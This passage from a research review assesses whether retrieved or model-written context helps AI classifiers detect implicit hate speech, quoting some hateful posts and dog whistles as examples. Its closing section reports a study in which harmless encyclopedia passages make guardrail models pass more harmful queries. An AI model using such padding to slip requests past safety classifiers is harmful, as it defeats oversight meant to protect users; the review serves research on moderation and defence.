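Some errors came from the linking. In one tweet, the software missed "bernie bros", a pejorative name for supporters of Bernie Sanders, and looked up "white males" instead. When Lin corrected the link by hand, the classifier classified the tweet correctly.

Brook and Markov repeated the Wikipedia method and found that it lowered macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.70. The software linked a name in only 45% of the tweets and worked poorly on names without normal capitalization. In a sample of 100 tweets, 18 of its 79 links were wrong and it missed another 28 names. For a tweet about "trump" seeking visas for foreign workers, it returned a description of trump cards.

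The replication used a newer embedding model and nearly twice as many tweets, a smaller share of them hateful, so it doesn't prove the original result wrong. Still, a platform shouldn't count on a ten-point gain that disappeared in the only close replication.

### Context written by a language model

For their own method, Brook and Markov used Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of the encyclopedia. They asked it to give background on each tweet, including any implicit meaning or sarcasm, obscure names and relevant world knowledge. The prompt didn't mention hate speech. For the tweet about Trump, Gemini's output covered the visa programme and the controversy over his use of it.

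Gemini generated this context from its training rather than retrieving it from a source, and nothing in the system checked it. For the tweet about Israeli Jews moving to Berlin, the context included a guess that the hashtag #swrm referred to Südwestrundfunk, a German broadcaster.

The final classifier was a small network with about a million parameters, which received embeddings instead of text. Brook and Markov tried four ways of combining the context with the tweet:

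- They added the context to the end of the tweet and made one embedding of the whole text.
- They embedded the tweet and the context separately and gave the network both lists of numbers.
- They turned the context into a single embedding and inserted it before the words of the tweet while a second model was encoding them.
- They had Gemini rewrite the tweet to include the context.

The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten runs.

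| Input | Hateful or not | Type of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia summaries, embedded together with the tweet | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| ConceptNet, kept separate from the tweet | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Gemini's context, embedded together with the tweet | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Gemini's context, embedded separately | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Gemini's context, inserted during encoding | 0.71 | 0.47 |
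| Tweet rewritten by Gemini | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| No network: Gemini classifies the tweet itself | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Embedding the tweet and the context separately worked best, probably because the context is so much longer. The average tweet has 17 tokens and the average context 78, so a single embedding of both mostly represents the context. With two embeddings, the network can learn how much weight to give each. Rewriting the tweet also changes the writer's wording, which may be what conveys the hostility.

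Gemini's advantage over the older sources is smaller than it looks. Brook and Markov embedded the Wikipedia summaries together with the tweet but kept ConceptNet separate. When combined with the tweet in the same way, Gemini's context beat Wikipedia by three points but ConceptNet by only one. ConceptNet also doesn't require running a language model on every post.

Some of the gain may also come from Gemini's judgment rather than its knowledge. The prompt asked only for background, but Gemini's response to a tweet urging "#aryan men & women" to rise up came close to classifying it as hate speech. Gemini linked the tweet to the "great replacement" conspiracy theory and added that people often use such rhetoric to incite violence against minorities.

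The gains were also uneven across the types of implicit hate. With separate embeddings, F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.61 for threats and by 0.02 each for incitement, inferiority and irony. It didn't change for stereotyping or white grievance. Gemini itself scored very low at naming the type, including an F1 of 0.08 for incitement. But it received only the category names, which can be misleading, so the low score is weak evidence that it misunderstood the tweets.

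Brook and Markov also tested misogynous memes. Context written by Gemini raised the small network's macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, while Gemini scored 0.86 when it classified the memes itself. A small classifier can therefore benefit from a larger model's knowledge, although the added text also caused it to misclassify some posts that it had classified correctly without the context. The experiment is much less relevant to a platform that already uses a large model to make the decision, because that model may already contain the information Gemini supplied.

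### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression that has an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful one for insiders. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn et al., 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most readers and "Jewish" to some antisemites. If challenged, the writer can claim to have meant only the ordinary sense.

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the kind of insider who uses it, an explanation with its source, and a real example. A moderation system could use these entries as a retrieval library.

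They also tested whether GPT-3, a model from 2020, could already explain the hidden meanings. When the prompt simply asked what a term meant, only 8.5% of the answers included the hidden meaning. When the prompt also defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant, 54.3% did. Across all 12 versions of the prompt, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80.3% of the terms at least once. It often needed a cue to produce a meaning it had already learned, and adding a cue is simpler than adding a retrieval library. It answered correctly 29.4% of the time for online slang and 56.0% of the time for terms from formal politics.

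Later models did better, but still had trouble explaining what they found. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested four models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. With a few examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini was 86.7% accurate at detecting whether a sentence contained one and 73.5% accurate at defining the term. Crowdworkers scored 66.8% and 47.3%, even though they chose their definitions from a list.

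A glossary match shows only that a term could be coded. The glossary includes "family values" and "law and order", which many people use with no hidden meaning. Kruk and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They prompted the model with a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asked it to pick out the sentences that used the coded meaning. For "soy", for example, the model had to separate remarks about soybeans from insults that call a man weak and effeminate.

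GPT-4 did best, especially when the team kept only answers that stayed the same over three or five runs. Gemini's results got much worse under that rule because its answers varied. The setup resembles a system that retrieves glossary entries, but the models always received the coded meaning, so the test can't show how much the entry helped. The test was also small, with 124 sentences and 13 terms.

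Glossary entries should probably include a word's ordinary meanings too. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, explain that fixed word lists flag many harmless posts because the lists don't separate a word's senses. Their lexicon gives 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory or hateful ones for 19 words, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet", that gained a derogatory sense and kept their old ones. A moderation library would need far more words, but the format would suit it.

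### Looking up derogatory terms in a vocabulary

In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks up terms while judging a post. They built vocabularies of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek, and left out common slurs. The software reduces each word in a post to its dictionary form and searches for exact matches. It then gives the matching entry to a language model, which decides whether the post uses the term offensively. Liartis and colleagues list RAG as future work, but this lookup is already a simple form of it.

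Alongside the lookup, the model runs a second check, which doesn't use the vocabulary, for attacks on people's identity. The system flags a post if either check does. The team compared the whole system with the second check alone on 1,600 tweets, which they had relabelled because the original labels didn't fit their definition of hate speech. Each arrow runs from the result for the second check alone to the result for the whole system.

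| Language and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| English, Llama-based 8B | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| French, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| French, Llama-based 8B | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
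| Greek, Llama-based 8B | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.84 |

Recall rose in every case, but not only because of the added knowledge. Any system that flags a post when either of two checks does will tend to catch more. The vocabulary check also covers derogatory words that aren't aimed at a member of the group, as when someone calls a friend a "sissy". The other check mostly doesn't cover these words, and it improved only slightly when the team instructed it to look for them.

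The English results are also hard to explain by missing knowledge alone. Claude gained six points and the much smaller Llama-based model gained none, although it could presumably define fewer of the terms. A cleaner test would run the same prompt with and without the matching entry.

Most of the vocabulary entries are insults, so the experiment is better evidence about rare derogatory words than about allusion. Liartis and colleagues note that large models already recognize many common slurs and expect the vocabulary to matter most for rare or new terms. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and newer models probably recognize more of the entries.

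### Stereotypes from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, so a system can follow the links from a group to the stereotypes about it. Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Stereotypes*, built one from Italian tweets for which annotators had marked the target and written out the implied stereotype. For a new tweet about immigrants, the system randomly retrieves up to 20 stereotypes from earlier tweets with the same target, such as "they don't respect the law" or "they deal drugs". A language model then generates a stereotype that the new tweet may imply.

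All three small models tested gave answers closer to the annotators' when they had the retrieved stereotypes. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, Gemma 2 rose from 0.521 to 0.596, Llama 3.1 from 0.571 to 0.618 and Mistral from 0.573 to 0.608. Three human raters also scored every model higher with the graph.

Part of the gain may come from matching the dataset's wording, because the stereotypes in the graph and the correct answers come from the same dataset. The system also received the correct target for every tweet, which a real platform would have to work out. The graph didn't solve the problem of irony. For a sarcastic tweet about pro-European "indoctrination" on television, the model answered that foreigners are welcome, with and without the graph.

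Cuccarini and colleagues didn't test whether the graph helps decide if a tweet is hateful. Every tweet in their test contained hate or a stereotype. On ordinary posts, a list of 20 hostile beliefs about immigrants could make a harmless remark about immigration look suspicious. However, they cite an earlier system, MetaTox, which used a graph of toxic content to classify English posts and reduced false alarms.

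### Terms the model knows and terms it doesn't

Examples of how insiders use a term can help a model interpret the term correctly. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied slang from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and from a forum for incels, a misogynistic subculture. Llama 3.3 interpreted "roping", incel slang for suicide, as forming romantic relationships. When the prompt contained only the term and a definition of in-group language, 44.7% of the model's definitions of incel terms were correct, compared with 90.3% when it was given ten posts that used the term.

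The longer prompt also named the forum and its ideology, so the posts may not account for the whole gain. Incel slang is unusually easy to work out, because users build many words from the same parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". The models did worse on Stormfront's terms. In a related test, the models had to classify words as in-group language or not. Adding posts raised recall for most of them but lowered precision.

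In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge Chinese posts that contain new coded terms, which takes more than defining the terms. For example, "Android" can be an insult for people seen as having lower status than owners of Apple phones. Their system, SeTox, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned to pick out a suspicious term, search for it on Google and use the results to judge the post.

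The team first asked the original Qwen model to explain each term, then sorted the terms by whether its explanation gave the coded meaning. The table shows the share of toxic posts that each system detected.

| System | Terms the original model knew | Terms it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before fine-tuning | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuned, no search | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| SeTox: fine-tuned, with search | 91.7% | 94.1% |
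| Qwen3-Max, no search | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no search | 92.1% | 91.5% |

Search added nine points, or about 21 posts, for terms the model didn't know. It added only one point, or about three posts, for terms the model already knew, which could easily be chance. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference than search in both groups. It may have taught the model to suspect odd uses of ordinary words, since the model sometimes gave the right label for the wrong reason without search. The reported scores imply that SeTox wrongly flagged only about two of the 134 harmless posts.

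Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, came close to SeTox on the unknown terms without searching. A term too new for one model's training data can appear in the next model's, so any particular library entry helps less once the platform upgrades. But every model's training data ends at some date. Qwen2.5's ended in October 2023, before the insult "spring mountain philosophy" came out of a television gala in February 2024. Without search, the model made up a meaning for the phrase and misjudged the post.

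The test favours search because a term entered the collection only if another model could find its toxic meaning in Google's top nine results. SeTox was therefore looking up terms whose meaning Google was already known to return. The collection covers sex, crime and politically sensitive topics as well as insults, so the results aren't specific to hate speech.

Real coded terms may circulate for months before anyone explains them online. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for finding new dog whistles in large collections of social media posts, and the existing methods did very poorly. If "suitcase families" were slang on only a few streets, neither a newer model nor a web search would be likely to explain it. A moderator or user who knew the phrase would need to add it to the platform's library.

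## Are the gains larger on implicit than on explicit hate?

The gains are probably larger on implicit hate, but the evidence is indirect. No published study seems to have tested one system with and without retrieval on explicit and implicit posts from the same source and scored the two types separately. Classifiers miss more implicit than explicit hate, which leaves more errors for retrieved text to fix. In the two studies closest to a direct test, added text mostly helped on the less obvious posts and hurt on the more obvious ones.

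### The gap without retrieval

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024. Two of their four datasets, HateXplain and Civil Comments (a collection of longer comments), consist mainly of open hostility. The other two, SBIC and ToxiGen, consist mainly of implicit hate. Each cell gives the share of hateful posts missed, then the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged.

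| Service | Civil Comments (open) | HateXplain (open) | SBIC (implicit) | ToxiGen (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9.0% | 33.2% / 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
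| Google | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |

Every service missed more of the hate in each implicit dataset than in either of the other datasets. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably a mistake, because its reported accuracy of 70.3% would mean that it missed about 54% of the hate.

Part of the gap comes from where the services set their cut-offs. On HateXplain they missed few hateful posts but flagged many harmless ones. OpenAI's service gave a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one 87.3% of the time on HateXplain and 87.2% of the time on ToxiGen, so it separated hateful from harmless posts about equally well on both. A platform using such a service could catch more implicit hate by lowering the cut-off, but it would also get more false alarms. Trying that makes sense before building a retrieval library.

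Calling a whole dataset "explicit" is also imprecise. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, checked four general datasets against a list of 1,800 offensive terms. They found none of the terms in 20.8% of the harmful posts in HateXplain and 71.7% of those in an older set of racist and sexist tweets. Some of these posts may still be explicit, since a threat can be explicit without an offensive word.

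*SoftHateBench* (2026) avoids this problem by changing only the wording and keeping the hostile position the same. It turns openly hateful statements into 4,745 reasonable-sounding arguments for blaming or excluding the same group. Older classifiers, general-purpose language models and safety models all did worse on these arguments than on the original statements. The rewriting may have made some of the texts less clearly hateful, so some misses may not be errors.

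A recent result showing a large gap between explicit and implicit hate is hard to trust. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, trained and tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on several datasets. It was 93.2% accurate on openly hateful posts from Stormfront and 75.7% accurate on Latent Hatred. But only 24% of the tweets in their version of Latent Hatred were implicit hate, so a model that labelled every tweet harmless would have done about as well. The model ranked hateful tweets above harmless ones only 51.8% of the time, barely better than chance. A simple word-based classifier scored 31.2% on the same measure, much worse than chance, which suggests a problem in the data or the scoring. Cheremetiev and colleagues' classifier did much better on Latent Hatred, so the dataset is not that hard.

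Bokaei and colleagues compared explicit and implicit hate within one dataset of Persian tweets. Their fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models both had an F1 of about 0.84 on explicit tweets, but only 0.04 and 0.06 on implicit ones. In one tweet that Llama missed, the writer asks "British-bred mullahs" what colour of rope they prefer, a call to hang them. However, the test set had only about 43 implicit tweets. In about 17% of its errors on these, Llama did flag the tweet as hateful but gave a wrong or incomplete target, so it was probably somewhat better at recognising implicit tweets as hateful than its score suggests.

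GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, had a macro-F1 of 0.68 on the whole dataset without any examples, compared with 0.79 for the fine-tuned Llama. Implicit tweets made up 22% of the hate GPT-5 missed and 31% of the hate Llama missed. Bokaei and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 is better at implicit hate, but it could also mean that GPT-5 missed more of the explicit hate. Published scores for newer models rarely separate implicit from explicit hate.

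### The closest study to a direct test

*RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieval on two datasets labelled as implicit misogyny. The first has 1,120 Italian Facebook comments on news stories about women, and the second has 2,344 English messages from SBIC and Latent Hatred. The English set is less implicit, with more slurs and more jokes that spell out the insult.

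The system searched either Wikipedia, slang entries from Wiktionary, or two academic books about misogyny and anti-feminism. Every post in both datasets is misogynistic, so the study could measure only recall, and a model that flagged every post would have scored 1. In the Italian runs with retrieval, the model also had the headline of the news story.

| Text added to the post | Italian posts, Italian prompt | Italian posts, English prompt | English posts |
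|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838 | 0.771 | 0.966 |
| Headline only | 0.865 | 0.891 | – |
| Wikipedia | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.962 |
| Slang entries | 0.916 | 0.895 | 0.806 |
| Academic books | 0.923 | – | 0.723 |

With the Italian prompt, passages from the books raised recall by almost six points compared with the headline alone. On the less implicit English posts, the same books lowered recall by 24 points. A larger benefit from retrieval on implicit hate could explain this pattern, but Crescenzi and colleagues warn that the datasets also differ in language and in what the libraries contained that was relevant to them. Wikipedia searches returned something for 87.4% of the Italian posts and 3.4% of the English ones.

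The Italian gains also depend on the prompt. With the English prompt, Wikipedia lowered recall by four points and slang entries made almost no difference. Adding only the headline raised recall by 12 points, more than any library did with either prompt, and a platform already has the headline without retrieval.

The gain from slang is especially hard to explain. The search found a slang entry for only 9.7% of the Italian posts, or about 109. Recall rose from 0.865 to 0.916, which means the system caught about 57 more posts. If the slang entries caused the whole gain, more than half of the posts that received one must have changed from missed to caught, although the model had missed only 13.5% of posts overall. Some of the gain probably came from other changes in the prompt or from random variation.

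Retrieval also improved the model's explanations of the Italian posts, but not of the English ones. Two of the paper's authors, who could not see which system had written each explanation, rated how well the post and the retrieved text supported the explanation on a scale from 0 to 2. With retrieval, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.78 for Italian and fell slightly, from 1.35 to 1.31, for English. One Italian comment told the sister of a murdered woman to keep a "dignified" silence. Without retrieval, the model explained it as a remark about exploiting women for attention. With a Wikipedia article on the murder, the model identified the implication that women who speak publicly about their suffering lack dignity.

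### The published gains side by side

The next table lists the main results, each with the nearest available comparison without the added text. Gains in different rows aren't directly comparable because the measures and baselines differ.

| Study and model | Posts | Added text | Measure | Without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee, Qwen2.5 7B | Latent Hatred, mostly implicit | Labelled examples | Macro-F1 | 0.695 → 0.768 |
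| Brook and Markov, small network | Latent Hatred, mostly implicit | Background written by Gemini | Macro-F1 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, small network | Latent Hatred, mostly implicit | Wikipedia summaries | F1 | 0.65 → 0.75 |
| Crescenzi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Italian, more implicit | Academic books | Recall | 0.865 → 0.923 |
| Same study and model | English, less implicit | Academic books | Recall | 0.966 → 0.723 |
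| Cui and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B | Chinese, coded terms new to the model | Web search | Recall | 0.852 → 0.941 |
| Same study and model | Chinese, coded terms it knew | Web search | Recall | 0.907 → 0.917 |
| Liartis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | English tweets, mixed | Vocabulary entries | F1 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| Mnassri and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | English posts, mixed | Labelled examples and Wikipedia | Weighted F1 | 0.640 → 0.692 |
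| Chen and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Image prompts, several harms | Labelled examples | AUPRC | 0.908 → 0.938 |
| Willats and colleagues, Llama 3.3 | HateCheck, mostly explicit | Policy passages | F1 | Not tested → 0.988 |

The two pairs of rows that each come from a single study are the safest to compare, since the model and the measure stay the same within each pair. Cui and colleagues' pair is cleaner because both rows are in Chinese, but it separates terms by whether the model knew them, not by whether the hate was implicit or explicit. The first three rows use different versions of the same dataset, so comparing them doesn't establish, for instance, that labelled examples are better than background. Mnassri and colleagues' row is the least informative because their baseline's answers were almost random.

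The table has no good evidence on explicit hate. The only row with mostly explicit posts has no score without retrieval, and the rows with mixed posts don't report implicit and explicit hate separately. Hardly anyone has measured the gains on explicit hate, so we can't conclude from the first rows that they are smaller.

Crescenzi and colleagues cite the 2022 paper *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* for the opposite conclusion, that information about named people and places can help with explicit hate and hurt with implicit hate. The paper does describe its results that way, but its "explicit" test was to separate all hateful tweets from harmless ones, and 91% of the hateful tweets were implicit. Its "implicit" test was to name the type of implicit hate. The difference in results is therefore between two tasks rather than between explicit and implicit hate.

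### The ceiling effect

A model that already classifies nearly every post correctly can't improve much, and retrieved text can still spoil its correct decisions. Suppose a model gets a share e of posts wrong. Retrieval corrects a share g of those mistakes and turns a share h of the correct decisions into errors. The change in accuracy is then

change = e · g − (1 − e) · h

Retrieval can improve accuracy more on implicit than on explicit posts simply because the model makes more mistakes on implicit posts without it, even if the retrieved text is equally good for both. For example, retrieval might correct half of the model's mistakes and turn 5% of its correct decisions into mistakes. If the model initially gets 30% of implicit posts wrong, accuracy on them rises by 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.115, or 11.5 points. If it initially gets 4% of explicit posts wrong, accuracy on them falls by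 2.8 points.

Retrieval had little room to improve recall on the English posts in Crescenzi and colleagues' study. Without it, the model missed 3.4% of them, so even a perfect library could have added only 3.4 points. With the academic books, however, recall fell by 24 points, which is about 570 more missed posts. The ceiling doesn't explain that drop, so the passages, or the prompt that contained them, lowered recall.

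Comparing the share of mistakes retrieval removes can show whether it helps more for a reason other than the ceiling. In Cui and colleagues' test, search removed about 60% of the misses on posts with unknown terms and about 11% on posts with known terms. Search therefore seems to have supplied something the model lacked, although the 11% figure is based on very few posts.

A system with high recall can still improve by raising fewer false alarms. OpenAI's service caught 91% of the hate in HateXplain but also flagged 41% of the harmless posts. Kim and Lee's gain on Latent Hatred came almost entirely from fewer false alarms, and retrieving good examples might also reduce them on posts that are full of swearing but attack nobody. If so, retrieval could be quite useful on openly hostile material, but measuring only recall wouldn't show the benefit.

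Gemini 3 Flash's results on the posts Cui and colleagues studied suggest that better models will also reach the ceiling on some implicit hate. GPT-5's score on Persian tweets leaves much more room for improvement, so whether a model reaches the ceiling probably depends as much on the language and references in a post as on whether the hate is implicit.

### Giving extra knowledge only to the posts that need it

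If added text helps on some posts and hurts on others, a system could try to sort them first. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, built a system called FAID that does this. It sorts posts into three types and treats each differently:

- **Shallow** posts have a meaning that is easy to see, whether openly offensive or plainly harmless. A small BERT model classifies them directly.
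- **Targeted** posts contain clues to a person, place, time or event. A large language model writes an explanation of the post, and a BERT model reads both.
- **Context-dependent** posts are ambiguous without their background, such as "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." A large model guesses the missing context and makes the decision, following a written "playbook" of rules that it has revised while practising on ten labelled posts.

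FAID doesn't retrieve anything. GPT-4 wrote the explanations for the English datasets and DeepSeek-V3 wrote those for the Chinese ones, both drawing on what they had learned in training. The playbook tells the model to treat its guess about the context as the real context. In one failure, the system read "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" as a friendly remark and missed an allusion to the persecution of minorities.

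Wang and colleagues argue that factual knowledge helps reveal hidden targets but can add noise when a post, such as a sarcastic one, requires reasoning about context. They ran all three methods on each type of post to test whether each type needs its own method. The table gives accuracy in percent. State ToxiCN and ProsCons are Chinese datasets.

| Type of post | Method | SBIC | Latent Hatred | State ToxiCN | ProsCons |
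|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | BERT alone | 81.6 | 63.7 | 79.5 | 89.8 |
| | Added knowledge | 75.2 | 52.6 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| | Playbook | 88.8 | 71.0 | 83.8 | 76.3 |
| Targeted | BERT alone | 66.6 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 87.7 |
| | Added knowledge | 84.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 93.4 |
| | Playbook | 81.6 | 72.5 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Context-dependent | BERT alone | 66.2 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 85.6 |
| | Added knowledge | 71.3 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 90.8 |
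| | Playbook | 80.9 | 68.1 | 69.5 | 91.0 |

Compared with BERT alone, the knowledge method raised accuracy on targeted posts by 5 to 21 points and lowered it on shallow posts by 6 to 12 points. This is the best available sign that knowledge helps more when the meaning is hidden, because both types of post come from the same datasets.

The results don't support the argument about noise. On context-dependent posts, the knowledge method beat BERT alone on all four datasets, by 1 to 5 points. The playbook did better still, but it also uses a much larger model for the final decision. "Context-dependent" covers any ambiguous post, so the experiment doesn't test sarcasm separately.

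The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge either. The knowledge method uses a different prompt design from BERT alone. It also labels the test posts itself, without seeing the correct answers, and trains further on the labels that several versions of the model agree on. Any of these changes could have caused some of the gains or losses. Wang and colleagues could have isolated the effect of knowledge by running the same method without the written explanations.

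FAID's accuracy also depends heavily on which model writes the explanations and guesses the context. On SBIC, it was 82.3% with GPT-4 and 69.1% with Llama 3 8B. In the main comparison, FAID beat GPT-4 alone on all four datasets, but it used DeepSeek-V3 on the Chinese ones. When FAID used GPT-4 instead, its accuracy was 70.0% on State ToxiCN and 81.3% on ProsCons, slightly below the 71.9% and 82.9% for GPT-4 alone.

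Although the sorting model was trained on only five posts of each type, it matched the human labels for 81% to 94% of posts. Using the human labels instead changed final accuracy by at most three points. When Wang and colleagues tried a weaker sorter that was right about half the time, accuracy on SBIC fell to 51.9%. Bad sorting alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, because even the worst method for each type was right on at least 66% of the SBIC posts. The weaker sorter may also have disrupted the training of the separate methods.

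Sorting saved less work than one might expect, because FAID treated most posts as targeted or context-dependent and so made about 0.7 calls to a large model per post. It took 1.8 seconds per post on SBIC, compared with 6.4 for a rival system in which language models debate each post. The playbook was also more accurate than BERT alone on shallow posts in three of the four datasets, so the main reason to avoid the large model for those posts was its cost.

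## How can accurate retrieved text lead to a wrong decision?

True, harmless text can still turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Added context has made classifiers miss openly hateful posts they caught without it, and flag harmless posts they would have passed. Several studies measure how often this happens, but the explanations are still mostly guesses.

### New errors in Brook and Markov's system

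Adding background from Gemini improved Brook and Markov's small network by three points on Latent Hatred, but the network also made new errors. Brook and Markov compared their best system, which embeds the post and the background separately, with a network that received only the post. With the background, the network missed 158 hateful tweets (3.6% of the test set) and flagged 187 harmless ones (4.4%) that the post-only network had classified correctly. They made the same comparison for misogynous memes.

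| | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the test set | about 4,300 | about 2,200 |
| Hateful posts newly missed | 158 | 68 |
| Harmless posts newly flagged | 187 | 63 |
| Errors corrected (estimate) | about 450 | about 260 |

The last row is an estimate from the F1 scores, which imply roughly 100 fewer errors on the tweets and 130 fewer on the memes. Because the scores are rounded, the number of corrected tweets could be from about 370 to 550. The model with context therefore corrected perhaps four errors for every three new ones it made on the tweets, and two for every new one on the memes. Context probably didn't cause every change, since two separately trained networks will disagree on some posts even with the same input.

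Many of the newly missed tweets were short and explicit, such as "Yes kill all Christians". Gemini's background described this tweet as support for violence and added that many definitions treat such calls as hate speech. It also included neutral sentences about the number of Christians in the world and the history of the religion. The network still did not flag the tweet. It received the background only as an embedding, so it couldn't follow the text's reasoning the way a language model might.

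Another newly missed tweet was "Fight me, communists". The background described it as political antagonism, which seems fair, and communists aren't a protected group under most definitions. Some of the 158 "errors" may therefore be reasonable decisions that conflict with doubtful labels.

The clearest false alarm is a tweet that begins "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life". Groypers are a white nationalist movement in the United States, and Brook and Markov read the tweet as a warning against joining them. Without context, the network correctly did not flag it. Gemini then accurately described the movement, including its support for white supremacist and antisemitic ideas, and gave a roughly correct reading of the tweet as being about what happens to people who get involved. With this background, the network flagged the tweet.

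The same could happen with the slang note in the suitcase example. If a recent immigrant wrote "Please stop calling us suitcase families", the note would correctly define the phrase as a mocking name for immigrants. A classifier that relied on the note without checking whether the writer was mocking anyone would flag a post by someone it was meant to protect.

A similar problem occurred with one of the memes, which pairs four historical pictures of women with captions about what empowers them. Gemini correctly described it as supporting women's choices, but the network flagged it as misogynous. Brook and Markov point out that words such as "feminism" and "empowerment" often appear in mocking posts, especially in this dataset, so the network may have treated the support as sarcasm.

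Brook and Markov also suggest that asking a language model to explain how its background information relates to hate speech may produce hateful connections that don't exist. That can't be the whole explanation here, because they asked the model only for neutral background.

### How often harmless passages change a guardrail's decision

A flip can correct a decision or spoil it. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, call a flip positive if it changes a wrong decision to a right one, and negative if it does the reverse. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of items judged. Researchers can measure it without knowing the correct answers, but they need those answers to separate positive flips from negative ones. The effect on accuracy is then

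change in accuracy = flip rate × (positive share − negative share)

If 10% of decisions flip and 70% of those flips are negative, accuracy falls by 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30), or four percentage points. If half are negative, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of decisions changed. By the estimates above, context flipped nearly one in five decisions on Brook and Markov's tweets, and about 43% of those flips were negative.

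She et al. tested five guardrail models: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss prompted to act as guardrails. They collected 6,795 harmful chatbot queries from seven benchmarks and used BM25 to retrieve the five best-matching English Wikipedia passages for each. Each model judged every query with and without the passages. An encyclopedia passage doesn't make a harmful request less harmful, so a reliable model should give the same answer both times.

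On average, 10.9% of the judgments flipped, and 72% of the flips were negative. The share of harmful queries that the models let through rose by about seven percentage points. Flip rates ranged from 3% to 24% across models. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. About 90% of its flips were negative, so the share of harmful queries it let through rose by roughly 19 points. The two gpt-oss models had lower flip rates than the Llama Guard models.

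She and colleagues then ran the test on 1,569 safe queries from two benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Average over five models | Harmful queries | Safe queries |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that flipped | 10.9% | about 14% |
| Flips that were negative | 72% | 33% |
| Flips from "unsafe" to "safe" | 72% | 67% |

Most flips on safe queries were improvements. But in both tests, about seven in ten flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", which is an error for a harmful query and a correction for a safe one. She et al. call this a benign-context bias.

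The totals alone don't prove that the passages pull the models towards "safe". A model that flags most harmful queries gives many more "unsafe" verdicts than "safe" ones, so even random flips would mostly go from "unsafe" to "safe". The safe queries came from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms, so the models may have started with many "unsafe" verdicts on those queries too.

Varying the number of passages gives better evidence. As the number rose from one to ten, the share of flips on harmful queries that went from "unsafe" to "safe" grew from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4. The judgments without passages were the same in each comparison, so the mix of flips should have stayed roughly the same if they were random. These two models seem to lean further towards "safe" when given more encyclopedia text.

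### One passage or ten, relevant or random

A single passage caused many of the flips, and for most models further passages added only a few. A platform therefore can't expect to avoid the problem just by retrieving fewer passages, although for some models this would make the flips less one-sided.

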